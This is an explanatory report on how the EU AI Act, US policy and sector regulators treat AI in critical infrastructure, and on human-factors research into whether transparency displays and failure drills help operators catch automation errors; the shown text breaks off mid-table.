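Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification, the fact that an operator has to accept each dose is also a weak argument against treating the supplier's system as high-risk. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the draft treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so a person's involvement does not by itself take a system out of that category. A separate exception covers some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task,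 but a provider that relies on it must document its reasoning and register the system.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) will help companies but won't settle disputes. They state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Consultation on the draft closed in July 2026, and the Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November.

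### What the Act will require

Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, its limitations and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger health or safety. They must describe features that help to explain its output only "where applicable", so the Act does not require every system to explain every recommendation.

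Under Article 14, providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, override or disregard its output, and stop it safely. They should also remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a system's recommendation, or on the absence of an alert, without adequate checking. The operator at the water works could already reject a dose, but it is less clear whether Articles 13 and 14 would have made the supplier show that the dose depended on a single chlorine sensor.

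Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers "may" achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, so redundancy is optional. The article also does not require a backup to differ in kind from the main system. Two copies of the same model would satisfy a loose reading of redundancy, but they would probably make the same mistake on the same bad data.

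Article 26 covers training. It requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor the system, and to suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. An inspector could ask whether the night operator had any training on the model. But Article 26 does not mention practising how to respond to failures or return to manual control, so a course on reading the model's screen might satisfy it.

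A weaker duty on staff knowledge already applies to AI of every kind. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Since the Omnibus, they only have to take measures to support AI literacy and don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The European Parliament and Council justified the change by citing the burden on companies, especially small ones.

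The Omnibus also strengthened a duty that could improve training. If an owner turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the owner becomes its provider, and the original provider must now disclose known limitations and failure modes and give access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that sells general-purpose models could put such a clause in its terms, and an owner who adapted the model anyway would have a provider's full responsibilities but no right to this information.

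Breaches of these supply-chain duties, or of the main duties of providers and deployers, can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Providers of infrastructure AI assess their own compliance, so there is little outside checking before sale. Of the systems in Annex III, only biometric ones currently go before an independent assessment body. By contrast, the FAA delegated only part of the MAX's certification to Boeing. National authorities in the EU can investigate a system later, but by then it may be running in many plants.

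### When the duties apply, and to which systems

The Omnibus moved the start of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, including those for critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the duties because technical standards were late, national authorities were not ready, and keeping the original date would have raised costs. The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. Legal 500 found no further change by 20 November 2026 and advises companies not to count on another extension.

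The Omnibus moved industrial machinery out of the main regime, and the Commission must write equivalent safety requirements into the EU's machinery law by 2 August 2028. A supplier of pumps with built-in AI may therefore have to work out whether the machinery rules, the critical infrastructure rules or both apply.

Many systems will not have to meet the duties for years. The Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the deadline only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This rule applies to each type and model rather than each unit, so a supplier that sells one unit of a controller in November 2027 can still sell identical units in 2032 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, so a city-run water works may face a deadline that a private one does not.

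The exemption matters more in infrastructure than in most industries, because plants keep equipment for decades. It also gives suppliers a commercial reason to launch before the deadline and then leave the design unchanged, even where a redesign would be safer. Retraining a learned model on new data can also change its behaviour, but the Omnibus's recital on the exemption refers to changes in design and does not mention retraining.

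### The United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. Federal policy has also changed direction, according to a legal analysis published by Mondaq (2026). An executive order of October 2023 told agencies to assess AI risks in critical infrastructure and led to work on safety requirements. The Trump administration revoked it in January 2025 and told agencies to find and undo any resulting measures that hindered AI innovation. An order of June 2026 deals mainly with defence, directing agencies to strengthen federal infrastructure against AI-enabled risks and to give infrastructure companies AI tools for cyber-defence. It does little to address AI models that fail without being attacked.

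The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary, general AI Risk Management Framework. Infrastructure companies have found it hard to apply. At a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), participants reported that organisations were often unsure how to use it alongside NIST's cybersecurity framework. One participant described responsibility for AI risk as a "hot potato" that executives pass around.

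NIST plans a version for critical infrastructure, known as a profile, but so far has published only a concept note asking for comments. According to the briefing *NIST's critical-infrastructure AI risk profile*, the note expresses interest in fallback procedures, human override and staff who understand both AI and operational technology. Those topics match two of the four demands fairly well. But the note is only an outline, and the finished profile would be a specialised form of a voluntary framework, so it would bind owners only if a regulator or a contract adopted it.

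State utility commissions could impose such requirements, but as of August 2026 none had issued formal guidance on utilities' use of AI in their operations, according to Mondaq. Arizona's commission had opened an inquiry, asking utilities how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning. New York's order of September 2026 went further by requiring disclosure, but a utility can comply even if its system is badly designed, as long as it describes the system accurately.

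Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 is binding state law. It mainly limits the government's power to restrict private computing, but one section covers critical infrastructure that AI controls wholly or partly. The bill as introduced would have required deployers to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. It would also have required a fallback and a plan for running the facility without the AI. The enacted text requires only a reasonable risk-management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's. A good policy would include a fallback, but the statute does not require one.

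### Aviation and nuclear power

The AI Act's high-risk requirements reach civil aviation through the sector's own rules. When the European Commission writes certain aviation rules, it must take those requirements into account without disturbing the existing certification system, as the European Parliament and Council confirmed in the Omnibus. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published its first proposals for this in November 2025. The proposals, which do not yet bind manufacturers, cover data-driven AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and include specifications for assuring learned models, explaining their outputs and accounting for human factors. They matter because an aviation regulator can refuse to certify equipment that falls short, whereas the providers of a grid or water model will assess themselves.

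The nuclear regulators of Britain, the United States and Canada published a joint paper on AI in 2024. It bases the care an AI system needs on how serious the consequences of its failure would be and how much autonomy it has. A tool that sorts maintenance records would need far less scrutiny than one that could act on a reactor by itself. The paper advises developers but creates no requirements. Nuclear plants still need their regulators' approval under existing law, so a regulator could turn this advice into conditions for a particular plant.

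### Gaps in the rules

The table sorts these instruments by demand and by legal force.

| Demand | Binding now | Pending | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | New York's order: disclosure to the regulator, not to operators | EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027: instructions, interpretable output and human oversight. European aviation proposals: explanations for users | Joint guidance: documentation of outputs, logs and supplier disclosure |
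| Failure-mode training | EU AI Act: measures to support staff's general AI literacy | EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027: competent and trained overseers | Joint guidance: practice in checking outputs and responding to bad ones. Planned NIST profile: staff who understand AI and OT |
| No single point of failure | Montana's law: a risk-management policy, with no specified fallback | EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027: resilience, with redundancy as an option | Joint guidance: return to conventional or manual control. Planned NIST profile: fallback and override |
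| Safety before commercial pressure | None | EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027: fines, but no ranking of safety over cost | Joint guidance: cost as one factor alongside safety |

None of these instruments requires operators to rehearse specific failures of the AI they supervise, or to prove regularly that they can run the plant without it. None requires a backup that differs in kind from the learned model, or a separate sensor to check the one the model relies on. None limits how many utilities may depend on the same model or the same supplier's servers, or requires owners to put safety first when it conflicts with cost or schedule. Proposals to audit AI developers would not fill these gaps, because they cover the companies that build the models and not the plants that use them.

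In *Load-Bearing*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) treat dependence on a few suppliers as a central concern. They had earlier warned about the concentration of essential systems in a handful of cloud companies, and they see AI investment concentrating in the same way. AI also depends on data centres, power, water and telecommunications, and the networks that supply these increasingly use AI, so a power failure could disable a tool that operators need to restore the power.

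Their proposals apply established practices for managing new technology to AI in infrastructure. They want federal and state governments, companies and non-governmental bodies to act before AI is so deeply embedded that changing it becomes too difficult or expensive. As a precedent, they cite utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The comparison supports acting early, but it is imperfect because cyber threats come from attackers, whereas a sensor can foul or a model can drift without one.

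Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to intervene or reverse course. Their argument for acting early is strongest for physical design and staffing. An owner can add a training drill at any time, but it is much harder to add manual controls that the designers left out or to replace experienced operators who have already gone.

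## Does showing operators how automation works help them catch its errors?

The European rules and the joint guidance share the assumption that operators who can see more of what a system is doing will catch more of its mistakes. Experiments support this for some displays and some jobs. With others, the extra information made people faster but no more accurate, and in one nuclear simulator, crews given this information noticed fewer problems in the plant.

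"Transparent" also has two nearly opposite meanings in engineering. In remote control and computer networking, it describes technology that works so smoothly that users forget it is there. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use it for automation whose workings the user can see. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, call these "seeing-through" and "seeing-into" transparency, and they treat MCAS as a seeing-through design. They still see a place for such designs. A car's electronic stability control silently corrects for a loss of grip and saves thousands of lives a year, and they see little reason to show drivers how it works. The difference may be that Boeing's safety case depended on pilots recognising an MCAS malfunction, whereas nobody expects a driver to diagnose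 stability control in mid-skid.

### State, reliability and reasons

A display can show the automation's state, meaning what it is doing now and what it will do next, by copying values from the controller such as the current mode, the latest command and the next step. This is usually the most dependable kind of information because nobody has to infer anything. It can still mislead if the screen shows a command instead of its result. For example, a light that comes on when the controller orders a valve to close doesn't show whether the valve closed.

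A display can also show how reliable the automation is and what its limits are. To measure reliability, developers run the system on past cases with known answers and count the errors, ideally separately for different conditions. A model might be right 98 percent of the time in a dry summer and 80 percent of the time in a spring flood. Some systems attach a confidence figure to each output. These figures are *calibrated* if, for example, about 80 percent of the outputs marked "80 percent" are right. Calibration can lapse as a model drifts, and an owner can detect this only by comparing the figures with later outcomes.

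The third possibility is an *explanation*, a stated reason for one particular output. The most direct way to get one is to use an interpretable model, such as a short list of rules or a formula with a few terms, so that a person can follow the whole calculation. The explanation is then always faithful because it is the calculation itself. At the invented water works, a formula might add a little chlorine for muddy water and subtract some when the outlet sensor reads high. If the dose falls by 0.4 milligrams per litre because the sensor term falls by 0.4, the operator can see that on the screen.

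A large neural network has too many numbers for anyone to follow, so developers use separate software to explain its outputs afterwards. One technique fits a simple model to the network's behaviour and presents that model as the explanation. If the two agree in 95 cases out of 100, in the other five the operator reads a reason for a decision the network didn't make. Those five may well be the unusual cases in which the operator most needs help.

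*Feature attribution* gives each input a share of the credit for an output, usually by changing the inputs and recording how the output responds. Suppose the water works' model cuts the dose by 0.4 only when the chlorine reading is high and the flow is low, and tonight both are true. Resetting either input to its usual value removes the entire cut, so a method that resets one input at a time credits 0.4 to each, which adds up to twice the actual cut. The Shapley method, from game theory, switches the inputs from their usual values to tonight's in every possible order and averages the change each one causes. In the two possible orders here, each input causes no change when it goes first and a change of 0.4 when it goes second, so each gets 0.2. Both calculations are correct, but neither result shows the operator that the cut needs both conditions.

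A language model can explain a recommendation in plain sentences, but it produces them like any other text, by repeatedly predicting a likely continuation. Nothing in that process forces the explanation to match the calculation behind the recommendation. If a separate model made the recommendation, the language model may have no access to that calculation. It could write that the dose is lower because the river is clearer tonight, and an operator would find that sensible even if the river's clarity had no effect on the recommended dose.

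Even a perfectly faithful explanation also isn't enough for an operator to catch an error. At the water works, it would have given the high chlorine reading as the reason for the lower dose. That would have been true of the model, but the chlorine wasn't high, so the explanation would have helped only an operator who went on to doubt the sensor. Skraaning and colleagues note that interpretable models, like the explanation tools the joint guidance is cautious about, began as aids for AI developers, not operators.

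### More correct decisions, but more wrong actions

An operator can make a mistake by following bad advice or by rejecting good advice. Researchers count these mistakes separately because the overall score can improve while the more dangerous one becomes more common.

Suppose a grid control room receives 1,000 recommendations in a year and 20 of them are wrong. Without explanations, the operators accept 90 percent of the right recommendations and 60 percent of the wrong ones. With explanations, those rates rise to 97 percent and 75 percent.

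| Invented example | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 882 | 951 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 98 | 29 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 12 | 15 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 8 | 5 |
| Correct decisions | 890 (89.0%) | 956 (95.6%) |

The supplier could truthfully advertise that explanations cut operators' mistakes by more than half, but the control room would also take 15 wrong actions instead of 12. The explanations prevent about 69 needless rejections and add three wrong actions, so they are worth having only if a wrong action does less than about 23 times the harm of a needless rejection. That may be true of advice on when to pump water cheaply, but it's unlikely to be true of advice to disconnect a heavily loaded power line.

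### Experiments in nuclear control rooms

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) provides some of the most relevant evidence. It reports three experiments with licensed crews in full-scope simulators, which reproduce the operation of a whole nuclear plant. The first two covered small automatic functions in particular parts of the plant, such as controllers, protections, and interlocks that block unsafe combinations of settings. The researchers showed each function's activity on the screen next to the equipment it controlled, and added displays that let operators follow controllers and automatic programs in detail.

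In the systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) report that the additional information on these displays helped operators respond faster to minor and major upsets, detect more deviations, and achieve more of their goals, such as completing a start-up sequence. Operators also reported less mental workload. The second experiment also tested spoken messages. Operators felt they understood the situation better when the messages gave both the failure and its cause, but not when they gave only the failure.

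In the third experiment, a single automatic system carried out procedures across the whole plant, including a cold start-up, while operators supervised it and stepped in when necessary. In one condition, they had to work out what the system was doing from the plant's measurements. In the other, they had two extra displays showing its current step, alerts, planned actions and history. The displays brought no clear benefit. With them, operators were no more aware of the state of the process, achieved no more of their goals, detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked system information less often.

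Skraaning and colleagues cite an experiment from this research as evidence that seeing-into transparency can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks. Distraction fits the third experiment better than overload, since the operators reported no higher mental workload with the displays than without them. They may have paid attention to the automation's information about the plant instead of monitoring the plant directly.

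The experiments can't show why the results differed, because two things changed between the first two and the third. One system in charge replaced many small automated functions, and the new information moved from beside the equipment to separate screens. An AI agent that carries out switching plans on a grid would be more like the automation in the third experiment, so its designers shouldn't assume that an activity log will help. They could test the same information both beside the equipment and on separate screens.

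### The wider research, and who took part

Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments, selected from 1,714 search results, that compared more and less transparent automation in safety-critical settings. The trend favoured transparency overall, but it was weaker where people only watched a system than where they responded to its proposals or supervised it and could intervene. Although all 17 experiments made automation more transparent by adding information, only two found that this increased mental workload.

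The main weakness of these experiments is their participants. Twelve used people with no expertise in the job, typically students or local volunteers, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. Only four used people with relevant experience: one used nuclear operators, one used airline pilots and two used car drivers. About half the experiments involved military tasks. One experiment had participants act as air traffic controllers and accept or reject advice on keeping aircraft apart, but the review does not list working controllers among the expert participants.

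Results can also depend on how researchers measure *situation awareness*, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Some researchers ask factual questions during the task, and others ask participants to rate their own awareness. One experiment used both methods and found an improvement in the answers but not in the ratings. The ratings may measure confidence more than awareness, so operators who feel better informed may not actually know more.

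Nearly half the experiments followed one design framework, the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model. It adds information in layers, starting with the system's goals and current actions, then its reasoning, then the outcomes it predicts. Skraaning and colleagues consider the evidence too inconsistent to validate the model. Designers have put the same kind of content in different layers, and performance doesn't always improve as they add layers. A supplier that claims to follow the model therefore hasn't shown that its display works.

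### Does transparency help people reject bad advice?

In the laboratory study *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 undergraduates each made 200 choices between two uncrewed vehicles for a mission. A decision aid recommended one of them and was right 75 percent of the time. For half the missions, the display showed how the aid had made its calculations, which conditions it had considered and how they would affect each vehicle. This made the students more accurate and faster, and they reported less workload and more trust in the aid.

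That is a good result for explanations, but earlier experiments with similar tasks were less encouraging about catching errors. In two of those described in the paper, transparency helped people tell good advice from bad, mainly because they accepted more of the good advice. Their rejection of bad advice improved less. In a third, led by Adella Bhaskara, participants with more transparency rejected less of the bad advice and became worse at telling the two apart. The acceptance rates in the invented control room follow this less favourable pattern.

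In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found that more transparency did not make decisions more accurate. With more transparency, people checked the automation less often and no longer slowed down for high-risk decisions. The researchers counted this as a benefit, because participants saved effort without losing accuracy. In a plant, checking less often would also carry a risk, because checks that find nothing for months may eventually reveal a fouled sensor.

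Studies of AI advisers outside control rooms had raised the same concern. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Newer work has narrowed the concern. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) report that transparency usually improves accuracy but may also bias people towards agreeing with the automation.

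The benefit of transparency also depends on how often the aid is wrong. In an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, which the 2024 paper describes, transparency helped people reject bad advice when they knew the automation was less reliable. It did not correct their tendency to accept bad advice from highly reliable automation. The researchers suggested that people who expected the advice to be right may not have checked the information closely enough. Laboratory aids are wrong often, partly because researchers need enough errors to study. A student using a 75 percent reliable aid gets bad advice on about one choice in four, while the operator in the invented control room gets it in one recommendation in 50. The laboratory results may therefore overstate how many errors an explanation would help operators catch in a well-run plant.

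Explanations also have an advantage in laboratory studies, because the researchers define the rules of the task and design both the aid and its display. They can make the reasons on the screen match how the aid works. When an owner explains a neural network with feature attributions or text from a language model, the explanation may not match how the network works.

### Confidence figures

Showing people how confident a system is, so they know when to check its advice, can lead them to reject good advice as well as bad. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, about half the students saw whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident each time. When confidence was lower, they rejected more bad advice but also more good advice, so there was no overall gain. The paper describes a similar problem in a 2006 study of pilots deciding how to handle ice on an aircraft. Pilots who saw the system's confidence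 as it changed were less prone to automation bias, but many disagreed whenever confidence was low, even when the advice was right.

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested confidence percentages in a ship-steering task. Fifty-six students had to avoid collisions with help from an automated aid whose advice to turn was right three-quarters of the time. Half saw a confidence percentage with each recommendation. That half followed wrong advice 60.6 percent of the time, compared with 51.3 percent for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the percentages did harm, but it gives no sign that they helped.

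The displayed percentages may be part of the reason. The aid showed 75 to 80 percent confidence on the easiest problems, where it was never wrong, and 65 to 69 percent on the hardest, where it was wrong in about 41 percent of cases. This roughly ten-point gap understated the difference in reliability and made the aid look safer than it was on the problems where it failed most. The result is therefore stronger evidence against poorly calibrated confidence figures than against confidence figures in general.

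An earlier experiment by the same researchers suggests an easier way to provide transparency. They told 72 students in advance which factors the aid considered, including the rule that a ship should normally turn right and pass behind the other. The students followed correct advice to turn left 61 percent of the time, up from 48 percent in a previous study, and followed wrong advice 68 percent of the time, down from 85 percent. Both changes are improvements, but the comparison is between separate studies, and the aid had also changed, since the earlier version ignored the rules. The result supports explaining an aid's purpose and limits before a shift, although it can't show how much of the improvement came from the explanation.

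### Moving situations and professional operators

In many of these tasks, the situation doesn't change while the participant thinks, as it can in a control room. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* used a task in which the situation kept changing. People performed better with the automated aid than without it, but worse than the aid alone, and transparency made no significant difference to any measure of performance. The paper suggests that transparency may be less useful when a situation changes and demands a lot of attention.

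Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues ran a study closer to professional work. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, they asked 34 ship navigators to interpret the displays of a system that steers ships to avoid collisions and groundings. Transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their mental workload, but they took longer to understand the display when it included the system's reasoning. Navigators often have that time. If control room operators had only ten minutes left to decide, spending two of them reading an explanation would take a fifth of that time.

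*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* points out that studies with experts in realistic tasks have generally found benefits from transparency. The nuclear and ship studies both support this. But transparency is too broad a category to approve or reject as a whole, since the nuclear crews benefited from one set of displays and not from another.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a company that runs a high-voltage grid. The tool gives engineers a range of possible actions, with evidence for and against each, instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject. Engineers who see the objections to an action can check them, whereas engineers who see only the reasons for it will mostly tend to agree.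 The approach is promising, but its effect on errors remains to be shown. A useful trial would include some options that look good but would overload a line, and compare how often engineers choose them with and without the opposing evidence.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues also describe a proposed grid assistant that would alert the operator in advance when its confidence in its own actions is low, so that the operator has time to study the problem. The alert depends on the assistant recognising difficult cases, so it would not protect against errors made with high confidence.

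### Should high-stakes systems use only interpretable models?

Some researchers think that owners should avoid models that need explaining afterwards. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in 2019, arguing that developers should build models people can read for high-stakes decisions. She reasoned that an explanation that matched an opaque model in every case could replace the model. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which. She also argued that developers often don't have to give up accuracy for interpretability, because a carefully built simple model can often perform about as well as a complex one when the data consist of meaningful measurements.

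The opposing view is that tested performance matters more than transparency. Doctors prescribed some drugs for decades before anyone understood how they worked, because trials had shown they were effective. On this view, an owner should choose whichever model makes fewer harmful errors in thorough tests, even if nobody can follow its calculations. Skraaning and colleagues add that more capable systems have so far tended to be harder to understand, so a nuclear industry that refuses them may lose ground to competitors that use them.

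Whether an interpretable model leads to fewer wrong actions than an opaque one depends on the difference in their accuracy and on what operators do with the explanation. Suppose an opaque model gives 20 wrong recommendations in 1,000 and operators catch 40 percent of them, which leaves 12 wrong actions. If an interpretable model gives 25 wrong recommendations in 1,000, operators would have to catch 52 percent of them to keep wrong actions at 12. The experiments on rejecting bad advice give little reason to expect such an improvement. If the two models were equally accurate, operators would not need to catch a larger share of the errors.

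The case for interpretable models is stronger for engineers and inspectors, who can read the formula before the plant uses it. An engineer reviewing the chlorine formula could see that it relied on a single sensor and ask what would happen when that sensor fouled. Testing would reveal this weakness only if someone had thought to include a fouled sensor in the test data. A readable rule still does not guarantee that a weakness will be fixed. MCAS followed a short rule that its designers could read, and Boeing engineers asked about its reliance on a single sensor, but the design went ahead.

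A readable model also makes it easier to establish the cause of an accident. Skraaning and colleagues call this traceability, the ability of owners and regulators to learn how and why automation failed so that they can prevent a repeat. They treat it as a separate requirement from operators' understanding. A log of inputs, outputs and software versions would support traceability even if operators never looked at it during a shift.

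An interpretable model is the better default for setting a chlorine dose from five sensors, and an owner who wants an opaque one should have to show a worthwhile gain in accuracy. For recognising a cracked insulator in a drone photograph, an interpretable model of comparable accuracy may not exist, so the owner has to rely on testing the model and having a person inspect the part. Both kinds of model should be tested under the plant's likely faults before they go into use.

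### Which displays have support, and for which tasks

The evidence is strongest for showing operators what many small automatic functions are doing, next to the equipment concerned. The evidence for showing them the automation's reasons is weaker and depends on the task.

| What operators see | Task | Support |
|---|---|---|
| State and activity, beside the equipment | Running a plant with many local automatic functions | Good: two simulator experiments with licensed nuclear crews |
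| Activity of one plant-wide system, on separate screens | Supervising automated procedures | Poor: no clear benefit and fewer deviations detected |
| Reasons and predicted outcomes | Deciding whether to follow advice, with time to think | Moderate for overall accuracy, mostly among non-experts; inconsistent for rejecting bad advice |
| Reasons | Fast-changing situations | Weak: no significant effect in one study, slower comprehension in another |
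| Confidence in each output | Deciding whether to follow advice | Weak: no overall gain in two student experiments |
| Evidence for and against several options | Choosing a remedy on a power grid | Promising design; effect on errors still to be shown |

None of these displays replaces an independent measurement, such as a hand sample at the waterworks. A useful display would show that measurement next to the automation's recommendation and highlight any disagreement.

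An owner will learn very little from ordinary use about whether explanations help its own operators. Under standard statistical assumptions, detecting a rise from 60 to 75 percent in the acceptance of wrong recommendations takes about 150 wrong recommendations with explanations and 150 without. At 20 wrong recommendations a year, that would take 15 years. Testing in a simulator is faster, because a single afternoon session can include a dozen wrong recommendations.

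## Does practising failures prepare operators to take over?

A simulator session that tests whether explanations help can also train the operators taking part. Experiments partly support this kind of training. People get better at catching the kinds of failure they have practised, and practice prepares them better when they can't predict what will go wrong in the exercise. Training is less effective against wrong advice, and it can't help with faults that are over before anyone could act.

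The argument for practising failures is more than forty years old. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators, who must monitor the machine and take over in an emergency. Operators then lose the routine work that kept them in practice. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training because they so rarely need operators to intervene.

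This problem can go unnoticed for years in a newly automated plant. The first supervisors used to run the process by hand and still remember how, but their successors never learned. A waterworks that automated its dosing this year might cope well with failures until its present staff retire.

### Why supervisors of automation take over badly

People who control a process by hand maintain their situation awareness as they work. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it up. Operators who have only been supervising may not have it when an alarm sounds, so they must either act on very little information or spend time catching up. This can happen even to highly skilled operators, because past training doesn't provide current information, such as how fast a tank is emptying.

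Skill decay is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while one who is out of practice tends to overshoot and correct repeatedly. The out-of-practice operator then can't easily tell whether the swings in the process come from the fault or from the corrections. Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often.

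Automation bias can affect skilled operators who have the information they need. They make an *omission error* when they miss a problem because the automation raised no alarm, and a *commission error* when they follow its wrong advice. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* gives an example from the 2003 Iraq War, when US Patriot missile crews shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The crews had followed the system's classification of the aircraft as threats, even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong.

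Research on vigilance has found that even highly motivated people can't stay focused for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens, so telling operators to concentrate harder won't solve the problem. Making them keep a log doesn't guarantee attention either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Training can restore skills and may reduce automation bias. Situation awareness depends more on what operators do during the shift, such as taking readings or choosing some settings themselves, and on how much time they have before they must act.

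### What happens as automation does more

Researchers compare systems by their *degree of automation*, meaning how much of the work the machine does. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* gives alarms as an example. An alarm that identifies the problem is more automated than one that only signals that something is wrong, and a system that also recommends a response is more automated still.

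A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation. For each one, the researchers calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if performance consistently improves as automation increases, −1 if it consistently worsens, and 0 if there is no consistent trend.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
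| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 (not statistically significant) |

More automation tended to help while it worked and to make operators worse at taking over when it failed. The correlations show how consistent these trends were but not how large, so an owner can't use them to estimate how many extra mistakes to expect.

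The trade-off was sharper when the automation went from analysing the situation to choosing an action. In the six experiments that covered this change, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for takeover. The takeover figure seems to rest on only two experiments. If it holds, there is a good case for having the operator at the invented water works choose the dose from a display of trends, at least on some shifts, instead of accepting a recommended dose.

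Jamieson and Skraaning, who ran the nuclear simulator experiments on transparency, accept that Onnasch and colleagues selected studies reasonably for the meta-analysis. But they doubt that such data can predict performance in a complex plant, which they think differs in kind from a simple system. Only three of the 18 experiments used experts. None trained participants by exposing them to a first failure of the automation, so the results can't show how much such training would help.

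### Which skills fade

An experiment published in 2014 compared the manual and thinking skills of sixteen working airline pilots, who had an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours. They flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. Only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (which shows pilots how to steer) turned off. Even so, the group's instrument scanning and aircraft control were mostly intact.

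The pilots made more frequent and more serious mistakes on mental tasks, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step, or recognising a failed instrument after the researchers had secretly disabled the warnings. Performance on these tasks was linked to how often pilots' minds wandered while the automation was flying. The experiment had no earlier scores, so it couldn't measure how much skill each pilot had lost. But a 1971 study that tested pilots after four months without flying found a similar pattern.

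These results partly qualify Bainbridge's account, since she expected fine manual control to deteriorate too. For the water works, they suggest that operators will probably remember how to type in a dose but are more likely to have trouble working out the right dose or recognising that a sensor is wrong.

A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked for a similar effect with learned models in colonoscopy. It examined how often doctors at Polish clinics found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, when they worked without AI. The doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of these unaided examinations after AI had become routine at the clinics than before.

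The result is consistent with skill decay, but the study was observational. It did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so changes in the patients, the workload or the choice of cases for AI could explain some or all of the drop. A comparison over the same period with similar clinics that did not use AI would help separate these explanations. The result also doesn't show that patients were worse off overall, because it leaves out the examinations in which AI helped.

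### Why experience can't replace training

Suppose a failure, such as a fouled chlorine sensor, occurs once in five years at a site with five crews. Only one crew is on shift when it happens, so each crew sees it about once in 25 years. If the failures occur at random, a crew has about a two-in-three chance of going ten years without seeing it. An operator who stayed with the same crew for 30 years would have a 30 percent chance of never seeing it. If each crew drilled for the failure once a year, it would rehearse about 25 times for every real occurrence it saw.

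If the plant had a dozen failure modes, each equally rare, a crew would meet one about every two years, but usually a different one from the last. Sharing reports between plants would help more. Sixty similar water works would together have about 12 fouled-sensor failures a year, which would provide plenty of material for realistic exercises.

Experience without failures can also make operators less careful. Bainbridge thought that operators would not monitor automation effectively once it had worked acceptably for a long time. One study, cited in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. An owner therefore can't assume that long-serving staff are the best prepared for a failure.

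### Practising missed alarms and wrong advice

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether experiencing failures in training works better than a warning alone. In the study, 23 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised alarms, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The students first spent four hours learning to find and manage faults by hand. The researchers then trained them with the aid and warned all of them that it could fail, but only one group saw it fail, when it missed two of ten faults.

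The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled most of them correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

| Aid's failure in the test | Students with only a warning | Students who had seen missed faults |
|---|---|---|
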